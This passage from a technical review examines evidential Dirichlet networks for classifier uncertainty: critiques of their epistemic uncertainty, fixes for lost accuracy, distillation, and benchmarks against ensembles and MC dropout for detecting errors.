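The highest average probability is therefore the default measure for detecting failures. Vacuity, like mutual information, is more useful for choosing which new examples to label. Shen and colleagues similarly use measures of total uncertainty to detect misclassified images, because an error can come from either source, and mutual information or differential entropy to detect out-of-distribution images.

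Even two measures of a Dirichlet distribution's width can give opposite results. Shen and colleagues tested how well a natural posterior network, a later variant with one density model for all classes, distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN. The AUROC was 67.0% with differential entropy and 17.8% with mutual information. A value below 50% means that the house numbers usually received lower uncertainty scores than the familiar CIFAR-10 images.

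### Labels do not determine the spread

Labels are enough to estimate class probabilities, because the frequency of each class among similar examples approximates them. The spread of a Dirichlet distribution is supposed to represent the model's uncertainty about those probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the data contain no comparable information about this spread. Estimating it would require a sample of different class probabilities for the same input, but each input has only one true set.

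Bengs and colleagues illustrate the argument with a coin that lands heads in either 7 of 10 tosses or 7,000 of 10,000. The second result should leave much less uncertainty about the coin's true probability of heads. The table shows the standard deviation of that probability under Bayesian updating and under the expected cross-entropy loss with a KL penalty of weight λ for each toss. With two classes, a Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution.

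| Method | 7 heads in 10 | 7,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating from Beta(1, 1) | 0.131, from Beta(8, 4) | 0.005, from Beta(7001, 3001) |
| Expected loss with no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss with λ = 1 | 0.248, from Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.248, from Beta(1.7, 1.3) |
| Expected loss with λ = 0.01 | 0.045, from Beta(71, 31) | 0.045, from Beta(71, 31) |

Without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the entire distribution is concentrated at 0.7. Narrowing a distribution without moving its average always lowers the expected loss, for the same reason that an ensemble's average prediction has a lower loss than its members do on average. The learned distribution therefore expresses complete certainty after only ten tosses.

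The penalty prevents this, but the spread then depends on λ instead of on the number of tosses. The penalty applies to every example, so it grows as fast as the rest of the loss, whereas the prior in Bayesian updating counts only once and its influence fades as data accumulate.

Shen and colleagues derived the general result. They showed that belief matching, posterior networks and the reverse version of prior networks all fit ordinary data by moving the output towards the same fixed target:

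Dir(1 + η(x) / λ)

Here η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities for input x. For prior networks, ν takes the place of 1/λ. If λ = 1/27 and an input always belongs to the first of three classes, the target is (28, 1, 1). If all three classes are equally likely, the target is (10, 10, 10). Both have a vacuity of 0.1. Dividing λ by ten changes the targets to (271, 1, 1) and (91, 91, 91) and lowers both vacuities to 0.011, although the data have not changed.

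Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) show in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* that vacuity at the optimum therefore equals K / (K + 1/λ) for every input, so it cannot rank errors. The average class probabilities can still rank them, because the target preserves the order of the true probabilities. In practice, vacuity varies between inputs because real networks do not reach the optimum and because the loss does not directly control their outputs far from the training data.

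The exact result does not cover Sensoy and colleagues' original loss, which uses squared error and a penalty that ignores evidence for the correct class, whereas the later analyses assume a penalty on all evidence. Even so, high vacuity under the original loss can reflect noisy labels, a source of aleatoric uncertainty, rather than the lack of knowledge it is supposed to measure. Suppose a two-class input is equally likely to have either label. With the penalty at full weight, the expected loss is lowest when the Dirichlet parameters are about (1.12, 1.12), which gives a vacuity of 0.89 however much data there are. If the label is always the same, the penalty never applies to evidence for that class, so vacuity can fall towards zero. Vacuity that reflects label noise may still help to detect errors.

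### Testing the claim

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a network learns from more examples. Shen and colleagues tested this by training several kinds of Dirichlet network on image datasets of increasing size. Accuracy on held-out images rose, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. Expected entropy, which should reflect only the noise in the data, changed when they changed λ. These results match the theory and are the clearest evidence against treating mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and expected entropy as a measure of noise in the data.

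*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard for how large the uncertainty should be. The standard is the spread of an ordinary network's predictions when it is retrained repeatedly, each time on a newly collected training set of the same size. This is only possible in a simulation, where researchers can generate as many training sets as they like.

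Jürgens and colleagues used a problem with two classes and one input variable, x. The probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and all training examples had x between 0 and 0.5. They trained ordinary networks on 100 separate datasets to get the reference spread. They then trained networks of the same design, but with two Beta parameters as outputs, on a single dataset of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

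Without a penalty, the expected loss produced distributions so narrow that they were almost single points. An entropy term with weight 0.01 made them wider, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. The mismatch remained at all six weights tested, from 0 to 0.5.

Some Dirichlet networks instead average the class probabilities before computing the loss. The parameters (1, 1, 1) and (30, 30, 30) then have the same loss, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, the estimated parameters varied widely with the random starting weights. Adding a penalty made them much more consistent, but only because it selected one of the solutions with the same loss.

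The reference spread is a reasonable standard but not the only possible one. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the architecture, loss and training algorithm, and they do not treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Their theorem about penalties is fairly weak, because it guarantees a mismatch only for some weight and some input. Shen and colleagues' formula is stronger because it gives the exact distribution that each weight produces.

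Bengs and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence because it does not show that uncertainty stops falling as the data grow. They measured the entropy of the fitted distribution for simulated coins, on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a flat distribution. For a fair coin and λ = 1, entropy fell from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. With λ = 10, it also fell, but only to 4.9. These final values are what a single penalty for the whole dataset would produce, whereas the paper's theory assumes one penalty per toss.

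Shen and colleagues also found an error in two of Bengs and colleagues' three proofs, which treated the differential entropy of a single point as 0 instead of −∞. After the correction, the theorem about penalties that are too small no longer holds. The theorem about large penalties holds in a stronger form, because no positive λ lets the distribution narrow to a point.

### A score can be useful without measuring knowledge

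The critics accept that Dirichlet networks can still detect out-of-distribution inputs well. Jürgens and colleagues note that this task requires only that the scores be in the right order, so their absolute size need not be meaningful. In Shen and colleagues' tests, which used mutual information as the score, belief matching separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 97.5%, and the original evidential network reached 96.2%.

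Shen and colleagues suggest that these networks resemble energy-based detectors, which are trained to produce large total outputs on familiar data and small ones elsewhere. Two of their experiments support this explanation. In the first, they replaced the usual loss with the squared error between the logarithms of the parameters and those of a fixed target, and detection was about as good. In the second, they varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always improved detection. A smaller λ raises the target total for familiar data regardless of how much the network has learned.

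This defence holds for some out-of-distribution tasks, but performance depends on the dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC for SVHN was only 71.5% for belief matching and 68.7% for the evidential network. The defence is less convincing for ordinary errors, because a total that is large on all familiar data does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect vacuity to detect these errors better than the highest average probability does.

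Users also cannot reuse one network's vacuity threshold for another, because a vacuity of 0.1 may be normal under one value of λ and extremely high under another. A clinic would have to set the threshold using its own labelled cases, as it would with an overconfident softmax score.

### Counting nearby training examples

Carlotti and colleagues try to restore the meaning of evidence by tying it to the amount of similar training data. Their method, density-informed pseudo-counts, trains an ordinary classifier and a density model separately and combines them:

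αₖ(x) = 1 + n · d(x) · qₖ(x)

Here n is the number of training examples, d(x) is the estimated density of inputs near x, and qₖ(x) is the classifier's probability for class k. The product n · d(x) acts as the number of relevant examples, and multiplying it by qₖ(x) gives class k's share.

The three outputs in the first table illustrate this. With no relevant examples, the output is (1, 1, 1) whatever the classifier predicts. With 87 relevant examples and equal class probabilities, it is (30, 30, 30), and with 27 examples and certainty about the first class, it is (28, 1, 1). Doubling the training set would change the last output to (55, 1, 1) and lower its vacuity from 0.1 to 0.053. This spread shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the spread set by λ. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution narrows to the true class probabilities if both models converge to the right answers.

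Posterior networks also count examples with a density model, but they estimate a separate density for each class and train everything with one loss. The new method needs only one density model and works with any classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the new method detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 96.6%, compared with 77.6% for a posterior network. However, the posterior network's classifier was much less accurate, which may explain part of the difference.

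An ablation that removed one component at a time shows more clearly what the density model contributes. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data.

| Version | Accuracy | Out-of-distribution AUROC | Brier score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 95.0% | 96.9% | 0.098 |
| Without the density model | 95.0% | 50.1% | 0.083 |
| Without the classifier | 10.0% | 96.9% | 0.900 |
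| Without the number of examples, n | 95.0% | 96.9% | 0.765 |

The method recognises unfamiliar images only through its density model, which has no effect on accuracy. Adding the same amount to every class's parameter cannot change which class has the highest one, so the method makes the same errors as the classifier it starts from. On familiar images, including the density model made the Brier score slightly worse.

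The method could still change the ranking of those errors. In a three-class problem, a classifier probability of 0.90 supported by 27 relevant examples becomes an average probability of 0.843, while 0.85 supported by 270 examples becomes 0.844. The method lowers confidence more where data are sparse, which would help if errors are more common there. Carlotti and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy, Brier scores and out-of-distribution detection, so they don't show whether the method improves failure detection.

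The size of the count is also partly arbitrary. A density must be multiplied by the volume of a neighbourhood to give a number of examples, and the formula leaves that volume out. For CIFAR-10, the density model used 640 features. Doubling the scale of every feature would divide all densities by 2⁶⁴⁰ without changing the images or the classifier. The order of the vacuities would stay the same, but almost every output could move to (1, …, 1). Carlotti and colleagues report that their results are robust to imprecise density estimates, but that doesn't give the count a natural unit. Vacuity is therefore clear as a relative measure of how common similar training inputs are, but its absolute value is harder to interpret.

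### Learning the spread from sampled models

Another solution, proposed by Shen and colleagues, is to train many ordinary classifiers and then teach one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, a form of distillation. This supplies the information that labels lack, because each input now comes with a sample of class probabilities, one set from each classifier. Bengs and colleagues said such a sample would be necessary to estimate a Dirichlet distribution.

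In their version, called bootstrap distillation, Shen and colleagues:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data.
2. Train one classifier on each subset.
3. Record the 100 sets of class probabilities for every training input.
4. Train a Dirichlet network to give those probabilities a high density.

If the classifiers agree more as the data grow, the target distribution narrows. As expected, the distilled network's mutual information fell steadily with more training data in the experiments, unlike that of the other Dirichlet networks. The method was also among the best at detecting both out-of-distribution images and misclassified ones, with a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC with mutual information averaged 94.9% over four out-of-distribution datasets, barely above the 94.3% for belief matching.

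How well a distilled network detects uncertain inputs depends on the models it copies. On CIFAR-100, a network distilled from 100 separately trained classifiers averaged an AUROC of 75.7% on the same kind of test. One distilled from random dropout samples of a single network averaged 58.8%, below the 66.9% of the original evidential network, which copies no other model. Distillation can give the Dirichlet a well-defined target, but that target is useful only if the sampled models disagree most on the inputs that should be flagged as uncertain.

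Training a Dirichlet network to copy an ensemble works best as an answer to the theoretical criticism, because the spread then has a definite source outside the loss, namely the ensemble. That doesn't make the spread the best score for detecting errors. For a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the highest averaged class probability detected errors better than mutual information, which measures the spread, and a network that copies an ensemble accurately should have the same weakness.

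Distillation also removes much of the computational advantage of Dirichlet networks. The finished network needs only one forward pass per input, but Shen and colleagues trained 100 classifiers to produce it, compared with the five usually recommended for a deep ensemble. Using fewer classifiers worsened out-of-distribution detection, especially for CIFAR-100.

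## Why do some Dirichlet networks lose accuracy, and can the loss be repaired?

A Dirichlet network can make far more errors than a softmax network of the same design. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) report an evidential network that classified about 36% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary network. The evidential network used ReLU to produce evidence and squared error as its loss, as in Sensoy and colleagues' original method.

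Other versions lose much less accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy for nine combinations of loss and activation, all without a penalty on wrong evidence. The results come from *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. The softmax network in that paper reached 75.7%.

| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
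|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 35.8% | 20.5% | 75.7% |
| Expected cross-entropy | 66.4% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Cross-entropy of the average prediction | 56.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% |

With an exponential activation, Dirichlet networks trained with any of the three losses match the softmax network's accuracy, so a Dirichlet output need not lower accuracy. The gap also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ReLU with squared error reached 95.4%, the same as softmax.

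### Why training stalls when there is no evidence

For a logit oₖ, ReLU gives evidence eₖ = max(0, oₖ), softplus gives ln(1 + exp(oₖ)) and the exponential gives exp(oₖ). Training changes each logit according to the gradient of the loss L, which is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂oₖ = ∂L/∂αₖ × ∂eₖ/∂oₖ

The second factor is the slope of the activation. For ReLU it is 1 when the logit is positive and 0 otherwise. For softplus it is 1 / (1 + exp(−oₖ)), and for the exponential it is exp(oₖ), which equals the evidence. All three slopes go to zero as the evidence does, and the first factor stays finite, so their product also goes to zero. Therefore, if an example has no evidence for any class, its label has no effect on the network.

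A softmax network does not have this problem. The gradient for the correct class's logit is its probability minus 1, which depends only on the differences between logits. An evidential network loses this property because it adds 1 to each class's evidence. When all the evidence is far below 1, every Dirichlet parameter is close to 1, and small changes in the logits barely change them.

The next table gives the gradient for the correct class, y, in a 100-class problem when all logits are equal. The three evidential columns use the cross-entropy of the average prediction, so their gradient is (1/S − 1/α_y) × ∂e_y/∂o_y.

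| Value of every logit | Softmax | Exponential | Softplus | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.99 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.99 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −5 | −0.99 | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0 |

Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential gives the largest updates when all logits are negative, followed by softplus and then ReLU. But at logits of −5, the exponential has almost no advantage over softplus. Its advantage is much greater when a network has a lot of evidence for a wrong class. With 1,000 units of evidence for the wrong class and almost none for the others, the gradient that lowers the wrong logit is 0.91 for the exponential and 0.0009 for the other two. With plenty of evidence, an exponential network trained on this loss behaves almost exactly like a softmax network, which probably explains much of the exponential network's accuracy.

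Pandey and Yu demonstrated the stall with four images of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network with ReLU evidence and squared error, without dropout or a penalty. After a few steps, it classified two of the images correctly, but the total evidence for the other two had fallen to zero. Accuracy was still 50% after 100 steps, while a softmax network quickly learned all four. In a larger dataset, updates from other examples can sometimes restore a stalled example's evidence, because all examples share the same weights. Here the only other examples were the two images already learned, which did little to change the evidence for the stalled ones.

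### Many classes and a strong penalty

Squared error makes the problem worse when there are many classes. When the network has no evidence for any class, the slope of squared error with respect to evidence for the correct class is −0.19 with ten classes and −0.02 with 100. The slope is flatter with 100 classes because each class starts with a count of one, and a unit of evidence changes the average probability less when the counts total 100 than when they total ten. For the cross-entropy of the average prediction, the slope is −0.90 with ten classes and −0.99 with 100. Squared error also cannot exceed 2, even when the network is confidently wrong.

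The penalty on wrong evidence cannot restart learning, because it lowers the evidence for wrong classes without raising it for the correct one. Early in training, a network that cannot yet distinguish similar classes may reduce the penalty by lowering its evidence for all of them, which moves more examples into the region where learning stops.

The penalty does not weaken as classes are added. If one wrong class has one unit of evidence, the slope of the penalty at full weight is 0.55 with ten classes and 0.63 with 100. Relative to the squared-error signal for the correct class, the penalty is therefore about ten times as strong with 100 classes as with ten. Pandey and Yu's results fit this calculation. With squared error and an exponential activation, a penalty weight of 0.1 did no harm on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 a weight of 0.001 cut accuracy from 75.7% to 43.0%, and 0.01 cut it to 1%,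 which is random guessing.

Users therefore have to adjust the weight for each dataset. The experiments in *probly* (2026) also combine squared error with an exponential activation. They use a weight of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Raising evidence for the correct class

Pandey and Yu's repair adds a term to the loss:

−v × o_y

Here v is the example's vacuity, which training treats as a constant, and o_y is the logit of the correct class. The gradient of this term with respect to o_y is −v. When there is no evidence, vacuity is 1 and the term pushes the correct logit up about as strongly as softmax would. As evidence accumulates, vacuity falls and the push weakens. In the 2025 version, the term switches off once the correct logit is positive.

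The repair makes the most difference when the penalty is strong. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy with the cross-entropy of the average prediction.

| Penalty weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.01 | 54.2% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 75.7% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 37.6% | 2.6% | 68.6% |

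At a weight of 1, the exponential network is less accurate than the softplus one, although the exponential is better in theory. One likely reason is that the exponential also strengthens the gradient of the penalty. Pandey and Yu counted the training images whose average evidence per class was at most 0.01, and found 50,000 with ReLU (the entire training set), 48,318 with the exponential, 29,483 with softplus and only 30 after the repair. Accuracy rises as this count falls, which is a good reason to think that examples without evidence cause the loss.

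The network loses little accuracy without a penalty, and the repair can then lower it slightly. In a test on mini-ImageNet with one labelled image per class, the repair lowered the exponential network's accuracy from 57.1% to 56.3% at a penalty weight of 0 but raised it from 27.4% to 54.7% at a weight of 1.

Pandey and colleagues later tested the repair with three activations, including a new one that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones. Each figure is an average of three runs. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

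| Activation | CIFAR-100 before | CIFAR-100 after | Tiny-ImageNet before | Tiny-ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 55.50% | Not reported | 33.08% | Not reported |
| Softplus | 75.61% | 76.09% | 90.25% | 90.63% |
| Exponential and linear | 75.50% | 75.86% | 90.15% | 90.58% |
| Exponential | 75.76% | 76.00% | 90.01% | 90.63% |

Replacing ReLU raises accuracy by about 20 points on CIFAR-100 and 57 on Tiny-ImageNet, while the repair adds between 0.2 and 0.6. The repair's gains on CIFAR-100 are similar in size to the variation between runs, but those on Tiny-ImageNet are clearer because the standard deviations are below 0.1 points. The ReLU result for Tiny-ImageNet should be read cautiously, because the 2023 paper, from the same group, reports 85.25% with the same activation and type of network. This 52-point difference shows how sensitive the ReLU evidence is to the details of training.

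### Does the repaired network find more errors?

The repair barely changes how well the network ranks its errors. Pandey and colleagues measured the accuracy of the most confident predictions on CIFAR-100. After the repair, accuracy rose from 99.20% to 99.40% for the top 20% of predictions and fell from 96.54% to 96.40% for the top half. Among the most confident 80% of the 10,000 test predictions, there were about 1,105 errors before the repair and 1,099 after it. The 2023 results were also slightly worse after the repair at 50% and 80% coverage. The paper's comparison doesn't include a softmax network, so it doesn't show whether either version beats that baseline.

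Calibration error could make an unrepaired network look better than a repaired one. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. At a penalty weight of 1, an unrepaired network had a gap of only 1.6% but an accuracy of 34.3%. Its predictions were close to uniform for many images, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The repaired network was right about 70% of the time, but its calibration error was 26.4% because it was badly underconfident. Underconfidence alone does not stop a threshold from separating errors from correct predictions, as with the two simulated models in Bernhardt and colleagues' study.

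Dropping the penalty would be the simplest way to avoid the loss of accuracy. Pandey and colleagues keep it because vacuity was otherwise low for nearly all CIFAR-100 test images, including those the network got wrong. This matters only if vacuity is the right confidence score.

### An early claim of better failure prediction

In *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, Tsiligkaridis (2020) reported that a Dirichlet network could detect failures better than an ordinary network, even when the score was just its highest average probability. Its training loss approximates the largest error in any class's probability and adds a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The table compares the two networks, with the ordinary network's result first in each cell.

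| Dataset | Failure AUROC | Precision-recall area for errors | Precision-recall area for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.85% → 92.01% | 47.09% → 61.59% | 99.23% → 99.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.22% → 90.54% | 51.99% → 61.45% | 97.97% → 98.29% |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | 86.78% → 86.48% | 62.62% → 67.48% | 95.72% → 95.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.90% → 82.97% | 83.47% → 83.85% | 85.68% → 81.55% |

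The area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors rises on every dataset, by more than nine points on CIFAR-10. But this area tends to rise with the error rate, and the paper's results table gives no accuracies. If a threshold rejects half of all errors and 5% of correct predictions, 53% of the rejected predictions are errors when the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and 64% are when it is wrong 15% of the time. The score separates errors from correct predictions equally well in both cases. An increase like the one on CIFAR-10 could therefore come entirely from a less accurate classifier.

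The area for correct predictions, which tends to fall as a network makes more errors, fell on three datasets while the area for errors rose. On Fashion-MNIST, the area for errors rose by 14.5 points with almost no change in failure AUROC, which suggests that the Dirichlet network made more mistakes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ranking itself was worse. At a threshold that accepts 85% of correct predictions, the share of errors accepted also rose, from 35.65% to 40.29%.

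CIFAR-10 is the best case for the method, since both areas and the failure AUROC improved, but a small loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit. By the AUGRC formula, if the ordinary network were 90% accurate, the Dirichlet network would leave more silent failures at any accuracy below about 89.3%.

Tsiligkaridis also trained a separate confidence network on the classifier's frozen layers, much like ConfidNet. This leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so the scores before and after can be compared fairly. On CIFAR-10, the confidence network raised the area for errors from 51.99% to 71.55% for the ordinary network and from 61.45% to 74.31% for the Dirichlet network. On CIFAR-10 and the two harder datasets, an ordinary classifier with a confidence network beat the Dirichlet network's own probability on both failure AUROC and the area for errors.

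### Accuracy and detection on the same recordings

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) report the missing accuracies. They trained the same network with different outputs and losses to recognise 30 spoken commands, then found the threshold at which 99.9% of accepted predictions were correct. The last two columns show the share of all recordings that each network accepted and classified correctly at that threshold, with predictions ranked by entropy or vacuity.

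| Network | Accuracy | Accepted and correct, by entropy | Accepted and correct, by vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.21% | 88.41% | 62.00% |
| Softmax with penalty | 96.84% | 84.53% | 80.36% |
| Evidential cross-entropy with penalty | 96.88% | 81.61% | 81.62% |
| Evidential cross-entropy without penalty | 96.68% | 75.58% | 47.14% |
| Evidential squared error with penalty | 96.55% | 80.93% | 80.93% |

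The softmax network is the most accurate and performs best at this threshold. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would handle 8,841 correctly without help, compared with 8,161 for the best-known evidential setup, cross-entropy with the penalty. Results at such a strict threshold varied between the five runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At a target of 99%, the two networks were much closer, at 96.47% and 95.76%.

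The penalty makes vacuity a much better score for detecting errors, but still no better than entropy. Adding the penalty to the softmax network slightly lowered both its accuracy and how well entropy detected its errors. On this evidence, a user who wants to detect ordinary errors has little reason to risk losing accuracy by adding the penalty, because it mainly improves vacuity and they can use entropy instead. However, the study covers only one dataset, and all its test recordings came from the same source as the training data.

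Hayta and colleagues also show why the two kinds of network are closely related. If the evidence is exp(oₖ) and nothing is added to it, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is exactly the softmax output, so training on the cross-entropy of that mean is ordinary softmax training.

### Adding a Dirichlet output to a frozen network

Another way to protect accuracy is to leave the trained classifier alone and fit a small Dirichlet model to its outputs. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, multiply all of an input's logits by one positive factor, A, and compute

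αₖ = softplus(A × oₖ) + b

A small network chooses the distribution of A from the classifier's last hidden layer, and the method averages the predictions over 20 random draws. Because A is positive and b is the same for every class, the order of the classes cannot change. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with b = 1, the first class has an average probability of 0.44 when A = 1 and 0.62 when A = 10, while vacuity falls from 0.42 to 0.09. Since A differs between inputs, the ranking of inputs by confidence can change. Chun and colleagues chose softplus over the exponential because large logits in a pretrained network could make exponential evidence too large for the computer to represent.

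The next table compares their method with others that they adapted on the same small datasets, which are 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 20% of the ImageNet validation images. For the precision-recall area in this table, correct predictions are the positives and the highest average probability is the score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 area | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet area |
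|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with an evidential loss | 86.81% | 97.94% | 32.97% | 56.99% |
| Dirichlet meta-model | 87.10% | 98.46% | 2.53% | 20.33% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.69% | 98.93% | 26.98% | 38.55% |
| Evidential Transformation Network | 90.70% | 98.99% | 79.61% | 88.04% |

The Dirichlet meta-model also uses a frozen network, taking features from many of its layers, yet its ImageNet accuracy was only 2.53%. So freezing the classifier preserves accuracy only if the added model ranks the classes in the same order as the original network, or if the user takes the prediction from the original network and only the confidence score from the added model.

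The table is weak evidence that the new method detects errors better than its rivals. A random score gives an area roughly equal to the accuracy, so on ImageNet it would give the new method about 80% and the meta-model about 3%. The ensemble's result is a poor guide to ordinary deep ensembles, whose members would train on the full ImageNet training set and not lose most of their accuracy.

A fairer test compares methods that leave every prediction unchanged. Chun and colleagues compared their method with static scaling, which uses one factor for all inputs, and with an earlier method that chooses a factor for each input. On ImageNet, both alternatives had a slightly higher precision-recall area than the new method when the score was the highest average probability. When the score was the total of the Dirichlet parameters, their areas were about 17% and 10% lower than the new method's. The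 new method was also better at out-of-distribution detection. For finding ordinary errors on ImageNet, one factor for all inputs was therefore enough.

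## Which method finds more errors on data like the training data?

In most direct comparisons, deep ensembles make the fewest errors of the three methods, but they don't consistently rank the remaining errors better than the maximum softmax probability does. MC dropout usually changes accuracy and ranking only slightly. Dirichlet networks sometimes rank their errors best, but they tend to make more errors, so a user can end up with more undetected ones.

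Most of this evidence comes from four studies. Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) tested MC dropout and ensembles on medical images. The other three also included Dirichlet networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for systems such as self-driving cars. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on several tasks. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled.

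| Study | Main networks | Test data | Ensemble members | Dirichlet networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henne and colleagues, 2020 | Six-layer convolutional network | MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs | 7 | Evidential |
| Bernhardt and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | Six medical datasets | 3 | None |
| Mucsányi and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | Evidential, posterior |
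| Paplhám and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and eight smaller datasets | 5 | Evidential, posterior, natural posterior |

### Ensembles make fewer errors but rank them no better

Bernhardt and colleagues ran MC dropout with ten passes and a dropout rate of 0.1, and found no notable improvement from more passes. The table gives their classification results. The results for the single network and MC dropout are averages over five training runs, and those for the ensemble are averages over five combinations of three networks.

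| Dataset | Task | Single network | MC dropout | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 11 organs on CT scans | 90.2% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| PathMNIST | 9 classes of colon tissue | 83.8% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| TissueMNIST | 8 types of kidney cell | 66.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| BUSI | Normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| RSNA | Signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays | 87.1% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
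| EyePACS | Sight-threatening disease on retinal photographs | 89.9% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

The first four rows show accuracy, and the last two show the AUROC of the diagnosis itself, which is the probability that the network gives a diseased case a higher score than a healthy one.

The ensembles gained 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on the first three datasets. The BUSI test set has only about 156 scans, and the gain there was smaller than the effect of classifying one more scan correctly. MC dropout never changed a result by more than 0.6 points.

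Neither method consistently ranked errors better than the softmax baseline, as measured by failure AUROC or by the share of errors accepted at an 80% true positive rate. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same with two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50. The scores were clearly useful, since failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset. But on most datasets, a threshold that rejected a fifth of the correct predictions still accepted a large share of the errors.

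These results have two limitations. The training and test images in PathMNIST come from different clinical centres, so that dataset is a mild test of distribution shift. Each ensemble also used three of the same five networks, so any two ensembles shared at least one. The small variation between ensembles therefore understates how much the results would differ with newly trained networks.

The ensemble's extra accuracy can still reduce silent failures. Bernhardt and colleagues show failure AUROC only in plots, so we have to assume a value for it to calculate AUGRC. If failure AUROC is 0.80 for both the single network and the ensemble, the gain in accuracy alone would lower AUGRC by 21% on OrganAMNIST, 11% on PathMNIST and 7% on TissueMNIST.

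| Dataset | AUGRC, single network | AUGRC, ensemble | Failure AUROC at which the ensemble loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 0.0225 | 0.0177 | 0.734 |
| PathMNIST | 0.0403 | 0.0359 | 0.765 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.1015 | 0.0939 | 0.765 |

The last column shows how far the ensemble's failure AUROC could fall before the ensemble left as many silent failures as the single network. On OrganAMNIST, it could fall by more than six points. MC dropout has no such margin. On PathMNIST, where it was slightly less accurate than the single network, it would need a failure AUROC of 0.813 to leave as few silent failures as the single network.

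### Dirichlet networks lead on ImageNet until accuracy counts

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it further with each method. The softmax baseline was 78.5% accurate. Most methods' failure AUROC was within 0.014 of the baseline's, but the evidential and posterior networks scored considerably higher.

They lost this lead when Mucsányi and colleagues used a measure that includes accuracy. This measure, which equals one minus AURC, is the accuracy among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. The table shows how five of the 18 methods tested on ImageNet ranked on each measure.

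| Method | Place by failure AUROC | Place by average accuracy among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 11 |
| Posterior network | 2 | 13 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 5 | 3 |
| Softmax baseline | 10 | 6 |

The Dirichlet networks fell behind the baseline because they classified fewer images correctly. They had ranked errors better than the baseline, but this advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy. This suggests that much of the advantage came from extra errors that were easy to detect.

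The tuning may have encouraged this trade-off. For each method, Mucsányi and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the highest failure AUROC on validation data. This can select a setting that makes the classifier less accurate, if the added errors are easy to detect. They also reduced the evidential network's maximum penalty weight from 1 on CIFAR-10 to 0.001 on ImageNet, because the full penalty prevented the network from learning.

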